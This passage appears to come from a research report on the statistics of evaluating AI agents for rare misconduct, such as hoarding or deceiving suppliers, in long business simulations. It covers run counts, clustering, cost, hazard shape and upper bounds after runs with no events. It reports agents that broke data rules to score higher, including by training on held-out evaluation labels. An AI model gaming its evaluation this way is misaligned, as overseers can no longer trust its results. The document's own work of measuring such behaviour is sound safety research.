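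The paper separates how often runs make a genuine attempt from how much the scores of genuine attempts vary, two outcomes that an average score mixes together. A run clears the hurdle, and counts as a genuine attempt, if its score beats that of a trivial answer by a set margin. In the galaxy task, 54% of completed runs failed to clear the hurdle, compared with 0.5% in a task on DNA sequences. Among genuine attempts in the three tasks that were pooled, about 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same configuration.

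That percentage depends on how different the configurations are. Wiedmann and colleagues compared very different configurations, from agents that received no extra information to agents that received a full recipe. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's pairings were so similar that more than 90% of the variation among rule-abiding runs was within pairings, judging by the means and standard deviations they published. The variation among identical runs also depends on the condition. In the galaxy task, every completed run with the full recipe reproduced the reference score, while about nine in ten of those without any extra information missed the hurdle. An experimenter can't assume that the variation measured in one condition applies to another.

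### What carries over to acquisitive behavior

All these studies measure how well agents do a task, not what they are inclined to do. An agent could earn almost the same amount in every run and corner a rival's supply in only one of them. The figures of 9, 36, 39 or 113 runs are therefore not recommendations for a study of hoarding. The formula used to calculate them also assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped, whereas a rare event is recorded as 0 in most runs and 1 in a few.

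The closest evidence on agents' conduct is a by-product of the flight study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked every delivered program and found that 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules. Five trained on labeled data reserved for evaluation, which is a fairly good analogue of gaining an advantage by forbidden means. The other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score. The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs.

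Of the 52 runs in each pairing, between zero and five broke the rules. For the pairing with five, the observed rate is 9.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 21%. So 52 runs give a fair estimate of the spread in scores but only a rough estimate of how often the agent breaks the rules.

An agent needs resources before it can misuse them, so the per-run rate of misuse is the share of runs in which the agent obtains resources, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it misuses them. If the agent obtains resources in 60% of runs and misuses them in 20% of those, the per-run rate is 12%. A new model that obtains resources in 95% of runs would have a rate of 19%, even if it were no more inclined to misuse them.

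Both shares are worth reporting, but the second needs careful interpretation. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that selecting runs by their outcome can bias an estimate of variation, and it could similarly bias misconduct rates. If deceiving suppliers helps a business survive, deceptive runs will be overrepresented among the survivors.

### An average that hides derailed runs

The original Vending-Bench results from February 2025 show how an average can hide large differences between identical runs, which is still a problem even though the models tested are long out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218 over five runs, from a starting balance of $500. Its worst run sold nothing and ended at $476.

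Backlund and Petersson report that only three of the five runs gained any net worth. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,375. The overall average of $2,218 describes neither group well, because it is about $1,150 below the successful runs' average and more than $1,700 above either failed run.

The standard deviation was at least $1,580, its value if the three successful runs had identical final balances. With that standard deviation, a conventional 95% interval for the average would extend from about $250 to $4,200. But such an interval assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and these runs fall into two clusters. Listing the five balances, or reporting that three runs succeeded and two derailed, would be more informative.

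Some other models were less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run, while the other four failed within days without making a sale. In the worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini, the agent stopped calling its tools properly and instead spent about 1,300 messages typing out what it intended to do. If exposure were measured by counting messages, this run would count as full exposure, although the agent had no way of acquiring anything for most of it.

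### Why a thousand opportunities can be worth fifty

An agent that has adopted a dishonest strategy tends to keep it, so its behavior varies less between opportunities in the same run than between opportunities in different runs. Five runs with 200 opportunities each therefore provide less information than 1,000 independent opportunities would.

The intraclass correlation, usually written ρ, measures this resemblance. If σ_b² is the variance between groups and σ_w² the variance within them,

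ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Observations from the same run are no more alike than observations from different runs when ρ = 0. They are identical when ρ = 1, in which case 200 observations from a run provide no more information than one.

In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues used this measure to study how consistently agents answer questions. For most models, they asked each question 64 times. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the correlation ranged from about 0.50 to 0.74 across eight agents. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 for two models at three levels of difficulty. The groups here are questions, so a high value means that an agent tends to give equally good answers each time it is asked the same question. When the groups are runs, a high value means that extra opportunities in the same run add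 little information.

The paper treats a low correlation as a sign of an erratic agent, but this can mislead when an outcome is rare. On the hardest GAIA questions, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, which the paper interprets as better consistency for GPT-5. The published figures imply, however, that the variance within questions was lower for GPT-4o, at about 0.04, than for GPT-5, at about 0.09. GPT-4o got almost everything wrong, with 6.6% accuracy, so its results varied little either within or between questions. A rare acquisitive behavior would create the same problem, so a study should report both variances along with the correlation.

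To see what the correlation does to a sample, suppose there are k runs with m opportunities each. The variance of the overall rate is

σ_b² / k + σ_w² / (k × m).

Mustahsan and colleagues give this formula for questions and repeated trials. If we write σ² for the total variance, then σ_b² = ρσ² and σ_w² = (1 − ρ)σ², and the expression becomes

(σ² / (k × m)) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is what the variance would be if all the opportunities were independent. The second factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

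For five runs with 200 opportunities each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is

1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9,

and 1,000 / 20.9 is about 48. If the agent took 10% of its opportunities, treating all 1,000 as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 12%. With 48 effective observations, it is roughly 1.5% to 18.5%, and even that is optimistic because it takes ρ as known.

With an average rate of 10% per opportunity, a correlation of 0.1 means that the underlying rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. Some runs would contain almost no events, while in others they would occur at about a fifth of opportunities, which seems quite plausible for agents that settle on a strategy early. The 1,000 opportunities would be equivalent to about 334 independent ones at ρ = 0.01, and to only about 16 at ρ = 0.3.

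The formula can be checked against the published GAIA results. GPT-4o answered the 26 hardest questions 64 times each, giving 1,664 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error on its 6.6% accuracy would be 1.2 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.304, or about 20, which multiplies the margin by the square root of 20, to about 5.4 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval with a margin of 5.6 points.

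As m grows, each run approaches the equivalent of 1/ρ independent observations, so with ρ = 0.1, five runs are equivalent to at most 50, however long they last. All of this applies to the rate per opportunity; for estimating the per-run rate, five runs provide only five observations.

### Planning a pilot

A pilot of five runs, done before paying for the full study, gives a very imprecise estimate of the variation. Even for a normally distributed outcome, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The number of runs required depends on the square of the standard deviation, so its range is much wider.

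| Runs in the pilot | True standard deviation, relative to the estimate | Runs really needed, relative to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

If a five-run pilot suggests that the study needs 40 runs, the true requirement could be from about 14 to 330. Pilot estimates are even less reliable when outcomes fall into clusters. For example, when 20% of runs derail, about a third of five-run pilots contain no derailed runs, so their estimates of variation cover only the successful ones.

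The correlation within runs is equally hard to estimate precisely. If five runs with 200 opportunities each yield an estimate of ρ = 0.1, a standard interval goes from about 0.04 to 0.49. The thousand opportunities might be equivalent to 125 independent observations or only ten. The estimate also depends on the formula. Mustahsan and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.43 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions when they used two trials per question, and 0.30 when they used all 64. Most of this drop probably comes from their formula, which uses the raw variance of the group averages. That variance includes some noise from within the groups, especially when each average is based on few trials. Wiedmann and colleagues use a version that subtracts this noise, and a pilot should do the same.

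It also helps to repeat both the runs and the tests of what each run produces. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, notes or supporting programs. Each run of such a method produces a new version of the agent. The study included 1,030 runs and tested every resulting version up to 16 times. Repeated tests of one version showed how noisy the test was, and differences between versions from separate runs showed how much the method itself varied. The standard deviation between versions ranged from zero to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark, so more testing would have helped in some cases, but only more runs would have helped in others.

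An experimenter studying acquisitive behavior can copy this design cheaply by running the judge three times on each pilot transcript. If its counts for the same transcript differ as much as its counts for different runs, the judge is the first thing to improve. A reasonable pilot for a vending simulation might use five environment seeds with two full-length runs each, so that differences between runs with the same seed can be compared with differences between seeds. Ten runs will give only a rough estimate of each source of variation, but they would reveal a large problem, such as a seed in which every business fails. Shorter runs would save money, but they would not show how much full-length runs differ.

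For each run, the pilot should record when and why it ended, how many opportunities it contained, and whether the agent ever had enough money or contacts for the behavior being studied. These quantities are much easier to estimate than the rate of a rare event. If the event never occurs in the pilot, its estimated variance is zero, which would wrongly imply that a single run is enough. To estimate ρ, the experimenter can use a related but more common act, such as making false statements to suppliers, although the rare act may well cluster more strongly.

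The plan for the full study should allow for the pilot having underestimated the variance. If researchers multiply the pilot's estimate by 1.7 after ten runs, or by 2.4 after five, the result will still be too low in only about one pilot in five, again assuming a bell-shaped outcome. A higher variance means more runs, and researchers can check whether the budget covers them before starting the full study.

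## What a run costs, and whether to buy longer runs or more runs

Most of the cost of a run comes from the text that the model reads and writes, and providers charge separately for each. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a study of web-search agents, calculates its bill by adding up, for every role that a language model plays,

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000,

with prices in dollars per million tokens. In a vending simulation, the roles would be the agent, the suppliers and the judge.

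The agents in LongSearchEval read 2,783 million tokens and wrote 60.5 million, or 46 tokens read for each one written. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, without discounts, reading would account for 90% of the agents' bill.

### Why the agent's memory matters so much

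Agents read so much because the controlling program sends the history again with every call to the model. If each call adds a tokens to the history, n calls read a total of

a + 2a + 3a + ... + na = a × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input. If the program sends only the latest W tokens, n calls read at most n × W, so doubling the number of calls only doubles the input.

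In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson limited the agent's memory to 30,000 tokens, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The 2,000 messages in a run include tool results, so the program probably called the model about 1,000 times. At up to 30,000 tokens per call, those calls would use up to 30 million tokens, close to the reported total. Nearly all of the 25 million tokens were therefore probably old text the model was reading again.

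*LLMZero* (2026), which used agents to search for good training settings, compared a fixed workflow that gave the model a structured prompt at each stage with an agent that kept its full conversation history. The agent's fees were 73 times as high as the workflow's. The two also made decisions differently, so the agent's re-reading of its history may explain only part of the gap.

Caching makes re-reading much cheaper. The provider stores the start of a prompt in processed form and charges less for that part when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. For Claude Opus 5.5, reading it back costs 5% of the normal price, or $0.20 per million tokens.

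The discount applies only while the start of the prompt stays the same. A program that drops the oldest message at every call changes the start each time and loses most of the discount. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of online stores, avoids this by keeping the whole history until it reaches 120,000 tokens and then dropping about 60,000 at once.

The table compares input costs under four memory policies, at Opus 5.5 prices, for an agent whose history grows by 500 tokens per call.

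| Memory policy | 1,000 calls | 2,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no caching | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Latest 30,000 tokens, no caching | $116 | $236 |
| Full history, with caching | $52 | $205 |
| Cut from 120,000 to 60,000 tokens when full, with caching | $21 | $44 |

For a run of 1,000 calls, keeping the full history with caching costs less than half as much as keeping a 30,000-token memory without caching. By 2,000 calls, most of that advantage is gone and the history has reached a million tokens. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), even Claude Fable 5.2 can read no more than that at once.

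The experimenter should not choose a memory policy on price alone, because an agent that has lost its record of a rival's debts will find it harder to exploit those debts. The policy is part of the experimental condition, so the experimenter has to choose it before the pilot and keep it for the full study.

The number of calls in a simulated year also depends heavily on the model. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 calls, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. After the first cut, the history averages roughly 90,000 tokens, so Opus would read about 36 million tokens and Gemini about 230 million. A budget based on a pilot with one model could be wrong by a factor of six for another, even at the same price per token.

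### From token counts to a budget

According to Andon Labs, a Vending-Bench 2 run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, each run would cost $1,200 to $2,000, excluding input tokens. For a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once if it occurs in 5% of runs, an experimenter would need 59 runs, which would cost about $71,000 to $118,000 on the same basis.

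The price of $20 is a reasonable middle figure for late 2026. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives $40 for both models, which would double the estimate. TecAdmin gives $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which would halve it. The three small models in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) cost between $0.47 and $0.60, so the same output would cost $28 to $60 a run. A small model is useful for finding faults in the environment, but its rate of acquisitive behavior is weak evidence of a larger model's rate.

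The estimate of $1,200 to $2,000 is probably too high. Andon Labs' figures for three models in September 2026 were $104 to $810 per simulated year. Dividing 60 to 100 million tokens by 3,000 to 6,000 messages gives 17,000 to 20,000 tokens per message, even counting messages the agent only received. It seems more likely that the total includes text the model reread, though long hidden reasoning could also produce that much. If all the tokens were uncached input at $4 per million, a run would cost $240 to $400, which is within Andon Labs' range.

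At the published fees, 59 runs would cost between $6,100 and $47,800. The bill for one or two complete pilot runs is a better guide to the cost than any of these calculations.

The cost per attempt varies widely among other long evaluations. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), 21,730 attempts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, or $475 per paper. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, ran each model 141 times and estimates the cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.44 a run, or about $202 in total.

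High costs lead researchers to run fewer repetitions. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, ran each model once, following the practice of an earlier benchmark where a run could cost thousands of dollars. It suggests that one run was enough there because averaging over more than 300 separate tasks leaves little variation, an advantage that a single simulated year lacks.

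### Counterparties, waiting and review

Every simulated supplier played by a language model adds to the cost of a run, and in a game with several agents, each rival may cost as much as the agent under study. Fan and colleagues use fixed rules to set the suppliers' prices and to accept or reject offers, and use a language model only to put these decisions into words. A small model may be enough for that.

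Fixed rules also reduce variation between runs, but they can prevent the behavior being studied. The supplier rules in E-Commerce Bench cover offers, acceptances, rejections and enrollment in a membership program. An agent that asked for an exclusive contract to shut out a rival would get a polite reply with no effect on the market. A study of such contracts would need a rule for them, or suppliers controlled entirely by a model.

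Adding runs takes less time than lengthening them, because separate runs can proceed in parallel while the days within a run must happen in order. At 5 to 10 hours each, 59 runs of the original Vending-Bench would take 12 to 25 days one after another, but only 30 to 60 hours in batches of ten. Faster output is available but expensive. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has a mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

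Reviewing the transcripts can cost as much as producing them. In PaperBench, an attempt at one paper costs about $400 in fees when the agent runs on OpenAI's o1 model. Grading it costs $66 with the smaller o3-mini as judge but about $830 with o1. In LongSearchEval, judging and checking sources took 38% of the $2,943 budget. The judging models processed less than a tenth as much input as the agents but produced almost three times as much output.

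Human reviewers usually cost even more, so Andon Labs uses language models to look for misconduct by the agents in its real vending machines. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of four false flags in a run and 100 minutes on a random sample of unflagged messages, then at $60 an hour review adds $160 to the cost of each run. That is more than the cheapest simulated year that Andon Labs priced. Longer runs usually need more review too, so review costs are not a reason to prefer them.

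### How the risk might change with length

Suppose a one-year run has a 10% chance of containing the event and the budget covers 40 simulated years. At the fees Andon Labs published, those 40 years would cost between $4,200 and $32,400. Whether to buy 40 one-year runs, 80 half-year runs or 20 two-year runs depends on how the hazard changes during a run.

If the hazard is a constant λ, a run of length L contains an event with probability

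1 − e^(−λL).

The chance of no events in 40 one-year runs is then 0.9^40, or 1.5%. It is the same for 80 half-year runs because it depends only on total exposure. The shorter runs yield slightly more first events because less time remains after the first event in a run.

If the agent needs money and contacts before it can misuse them, the hazard may rise. The Weibull distribution is a common way to describe this. It replaces λL in the formula with

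(L / η)^β,

where η sets the time scale and β is the shape. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard, and with a shape of 3 the hazard grows with the square of time. Halving the length of a run then divides this term by 2³ = 8. Twice as many runs recover only a factor of two, so they yield a quarter of the expected first events.

It is also possible that only some runs are ever susceptible, for example because the agent settles on an honest or dishonest strategy in the first few weeks. If s is the susceptible share, the per-run rate is

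s × (1 − e^(−λL)),

which can never exceed s. With s = 12% and a rate of 10% after one year, a second year would raise the rate only to 11.7%.

The table shows the expected number of runs with an event in each case.

| Plan (40 simulated years) | Constant hazard | Rising hazard, shape 3 | Only 12% of runs susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 runs of one month | 4.2 | 0.03 | 8.0 |
| 80 runs of six months | 4.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
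| 40 runs of one year | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 runs of two years | 3.8 | 11.4 | 2.3 |

One-month runs are the best choice in the last column, but they are almost useless if the hazard rises over time. An experimenter who chose them and saw no misbehavior could easily report that the agent is safe, even though it would misbehave in one in ten year-long runs.

These figures assume that a simulated year costs the same whether it is one long run or part of several short ones. If the cost of a run grows as L^c, the expected number of rare events per dollar grows as L^(β − c). With trimmed memory, c is about 1, so longer runs are better value whenever the hazard rises over time. With a full, uncached history, c is close to 2, and longer runs are better value only if the hazard rises faster than in proportion to time. This is still the case at a shape of β = 3, where 40 one-year runs yield 4.0 expected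 events and 160 half-year runs yield 2.1 for the same price. Any fixed cost of setting up a run also favors longer runs.

### What is known about real agents

No published study seems to have measured the hazard of acquisitive behavior over a long run. The closest evidence compares agents' ability in short and long attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of agents with different token budgets. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

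A scheme to corner a market might similarly take a minimum number of steps, in which case no number of shorter runs would reveal it. But AISI tested whether agents could do something they were told to do, and an agent that is able to carry out a scheme by month three may never attempt it unprompted.

The late months of a run can also contain very little activity. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents run an online store for 365 simulated days, with two action windows a day. Under a simple framework, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of these windows early in the year but only 23% by the end. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. Backlund and Petersson likewise saw daily tool use fall after about 120 days in all the models they examined closely.

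If opportunities fall by two-thirds, the hazard per day can fall even if the agent becomes more likely to misuse each one. Nine more months could then add little more exposure than the first three provided. This varies by model. Under the same framework, GPT-5.6 Sol used at least 99% of its windows in every 30-day stretch. It makes sense to plot opportunities per month before paying for long runs.

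### Dividing the budget within and between runs

For the rate per opportunity, there is a simple rule for how many opportunities to observe in each run. Let C be the cost of starting a run and bringing it to its first opportunity, and c the cost of each further opportunity. With k runs of m opportunities each, the total cost is k × (C + m × c). If ρ is again the intraclass correlation within runs, the variance of the estimated rate for a fixed budget is lowest when

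m = √( (C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ).

Runs should be longer when they are expensive to start, and shorter when their opportunities resemble each other.

Suppose it costs $60 to bring a vending business to its first wholesale negotiation and $4 to run each negotiation. With ρ = 0.1, the best run length is √(15 × 9), or about 12 negotiations. A budget of $10,800 buys 100 such runs, which are equivalent to about 570 independent observations. If each run continued for 200 negotiations, the same money would buy 12 or 13 runs, equivalent to about 120 independent observations.

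A small pilot gives a poor estimate of ρ, but the rule still works reasonably well when the estimate is off. With 20 negotiations per run instead of 12, the budget would still buy the equivalent of about 530 independent observations, and with four it would buy about 440.

The rule assumes that an early opportunity is as informative as a late one. If the agent behaves well in its first 12 negotiations and badly in its fiftieth, stopping at 12 gives a precise estimate of its early behavior but misses the later change. The rule also does not apply to the per-run rate for a full year, since a run that stops after three months cannot show what the agent would have done in the remaining nine.

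### A mixed plan

When the shape of the hazard is unknown, mixing short and full-length runs protects against the worst outcomes. The experimenter could start 100 runs, stop 80 after three months and let 20 continue for the full year. This plan uses the same 40 simulated years as the plans above. The expected number of runs with an event would be 4.1 with a constant hazard, 2.1 with a rising one and 5.5 if only 12% of runs are susceptible.

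If all 100 runs lasted three months, they would use 25 simulated years and yield an average of about 0.16 events under the rising hazard. Using the whole budget for 160 such runs would raise this only to 0.26. The 20 long runs therefore make a late behavior likely to show up, with an 89% chance of at least one event in the study as a whole. But 20 runs give a very rough estimate of how often the behavior happens.

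The experimenter should choose the 20 runs at random before the study begins. Continuing the runs that look most suspicious would find more events but overstate the rate unless the analysis corrected for the selection.

All 100 agents should also receive the same prompt, with the same stated end date. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max once concluded on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty places in its store. An agent told that it has only three months may similarly not try to build up power over its rivals.

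### What a pilot can and cannot settle

In principle, the timing of first events distinguishes the three cases. When the per-run rate is 10%, the share of first events in the second half of the year should be about half if the hazard is constant, about 87% if it rises with shape 3, and 29% if only 12% of runs are susceptible.

A pilot rarely contains enough events to show whether the hazard is constant. Ten one-year runs would produce one event on average, and 35% of such pilots would produce none. Even five events would be strong evidence against a constant hazard only if all five came in the second half of their runs. That would happen about 3% of the time if the hazard were constant and about half the time if it were rising with shape 3, so the pilot would miss such a rise about half the time. Distinguishing a constant hazard from the susceptible case would take 40 to 50 events, or more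 than 400 one-year runs.

Indirect evidence is much cheaper to collect. If cash, contacts and rivals' dependence are still growing at the end of the pilot runs, a rising hazard is plausible and full-length runs are worth their price. If they level off after four months, there is less reason to expect something new in month ten. Pilot runs can also track a more common act, such as lying to suppliers. If some agents lie repeatedly and others never do, despite similar opportunities, that pattern suggests that only some runs are susceptible.

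First events alone don't show whether some runs are susceptible and others honest, or whether the hazard falls over time in every run, because both produce many early events and few late ones. To tell them apart, an experimenter could save the state of several runs after three months and continue each one ten times. If nearly all the continuations of one saved state contain lies and those of another contain none, something in the first three months probably determined whether the agent would lie. For a rare act, this test would require too many continuations.

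All runs of E-Commerce Bench begin on January 1, and its promotions and disasters fall on fixed dates, so an act that appears only in November may be a response to the season rather than to the age of the business. Starting pilot runs in different months separates the two effects at no extra cost.

If the pilot does not establish the shape of the hazard, the mixed plan is usually better, except when the decision concerns only long deployments. For someone who wants to know whether an agent can work unattended for a year, one-year runs are a better use of the money, because predicting the one-year rate from short runs requires an untested assumption about the hazard's shape.

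## How many runs it takes to see a rare behavior, and what a clean record shows

Once the experimenter has settled the length of a run, the number of runs depends on the smallest per-run rate worth detecting and on the acceptable chance of missing it. If runs are independent and each contains an event with probability p, the chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)^n. The power to see at least one event is therefore

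power = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Solving for n, with ln as the natural logarithm, gives

n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p),

which we round up to a whole run. For a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 10% of runs, n is 2.996 / 0.105 = 28.4, or 29 runs.

| Per-run rate | 50% power | 80% power | 95% power | 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 7 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 32 | 59 | 90 |
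| 1% | 69 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of runs needed, and raising the power from 80% to 95% almost doubles it again. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gets the same figures, 299 and 2,995, for tests where each trial is a single prompt. A benchmark of 2,995 prompts is not unusual, but 2,995 simulated years would cost at least $311,000 at the lowest fee Andon Labs has published.

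The run counts in the table are for seeing at least one event with a judge that misses none. If the judge catches only 80% of the runs that contain an event, a 10% rate looks like 8%, and the study needs 36 runs instead of 29. An experimenter who wants to see the behavior in at least two runs before taking it seriously needs 46 runs, even with a judge that misses none.

### What zero events rule out

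The same equation tells us how to read a clean record. A 95% upper bound excludes every rate at which n clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After five clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the behavior's rate is 45%, so the usual five-run study cannot rule out a behavior that occurs in four runs out of ten. Lowering the bound to 22% takes 12 clean runs, and getting it below 10% takes 29.

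A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates p as 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With five runs p is not small, and the shortcut gives 60% instead of 45%. With two runs it gives an impossible 150%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, found by trial that 3/(n + 1.7), which is just as easy to work out by hand, stays within about 1% of the exact value from three runs upward.

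| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 | 22.1% | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Surgeons once had a similar problem with small, clean records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the reports. Eypasch and colleagues considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such report.

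Statistical software may print a different upper bound for the same data. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, but with zero events the lower end is zero and nothing can lie below it. The result is a 97.5% upper bound, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For five clean runs this bound is 52%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 45%. Either is acceptable if the report says which one it uses.

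The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a procedure for evaluating AI systems, found no false alarms among 20 components. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% tolerance it had set in advance. Splitting the same data more finely gives zero out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, which the paper presents only as a description. That caution seems right, because the tighter limit would be valid only if the 54 items were independent. A study of agents could likewise lower its limit by counting months instead of runs.

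Adding the upper bounds for separate behaviors overstates the bound on seeing any of them. If 30 runs contain no hoarding, theft, bribery or takeover of a rival, each behavior has an upper bound of 9.5%, and the four add up to 38%. But none of the 30 runs contained any of the four behaviors, so the upper bound on the share of runs with at least one is still 9.5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this as pessimism that compounds beyond the intended 5%. Defining the combined event and computing a single bound for it avoids the problem.

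### Choosing an interval when there is an event

The 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for one event in five runs is the exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. The lower end is the rate at which five runs would contain one or more events only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.025.

The upper end is the rate at which they would contain one event or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^5 + 5 × p × (1 − p)^4 = 0.025.

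Many evaluations instead use a normal approximation, which takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts

1.96 × √( r × (1 − r) / n ).

This works when n is in the thousands. With one event in five runs, it gives an interval from −15% to 55%. With no events, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if five runs had proved that the behavior never occurs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers should abandon it for small evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.)

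They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. It computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so the interval does not shrink to zero width when no run shows the behavior. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what we believe about the rate before the runs, and updates it with the results. The table uses a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

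| 95% interval | 0 events in 5 runs | 1 event in 5 runs | 3 events in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −15% to 55% | −1% to 21% |
| Exact | 0% to 52% | 0.5% to 72% | 2% to 27% |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% | 4% to 62% | 3% to 26% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.4% to 46% | 4% to 64% | 4% to 26% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

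However, their simulation drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about a tenth were below 10%, and the intervals perform differently when behavior is rare. If the true rate is 10% and the study has five runs, the normal-approximation interval contains it only 40% of the time and the Wilson interval 92%. If the true rate is 3%, the Wilson interval contains it only 86% of the time, because a single event pushes the lower end above 3%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. That guarantee is probably worth the extra width for a claim that a dangerous behavior occurs in at most a given share of runs.

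After five clean runs, the Bayesian interval in the table starts at 0.4%. It therefore excludes all smaller rates, even though a clean record is what we would expect if the rate were smaller. This happens because the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. With zero events, it is better to leave out 5% at the top only, which gives an upper bound of 39%.

All of these intervals treat observations as independent, so they suit the per-run rate but not the rate per opportunity. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster gave correct intervals at every size. Their published example needs adjusting before anyone uses it on runs, because it assumes strong clustering. Its prior gives a probability of only about 1 in 8,000 to an intraclass correlation below 0.1, and the correlation between opportunities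 within a run may well be that low.

### How much the prior decides

With few runs and no events, a Bayesian result depends mostly on the prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which carries about as much information as having already seen a events in a + b runs. After k events in n new runs, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k. The estimated chance of an event in the next run is then

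(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The table compares four priors that an experimenter could defend. The first two are standard ways of expressing ignorance.

| Prior | a, b | 95% upper bound after 5 clean runs | After 59 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5, 0.5 | 31% | 3.2% |
| Behavior thought to occur in about 2% of runs | 1, 49 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| Earlier model misbehaved in 4 of 20 runs | 5, 17 | 32% | 11% |

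After five clean runs, the bounds range from 5.4% to 39%. The low figure in the third row comes almost entirely from the prior, which gives a bound of 5.9% before any runs. A report that gave only the 5.4% would be presenting an opinion as a measurement. After 59 runs, the two uninformative priors give much closer bounds, but the earlier model's record still has a large effect.

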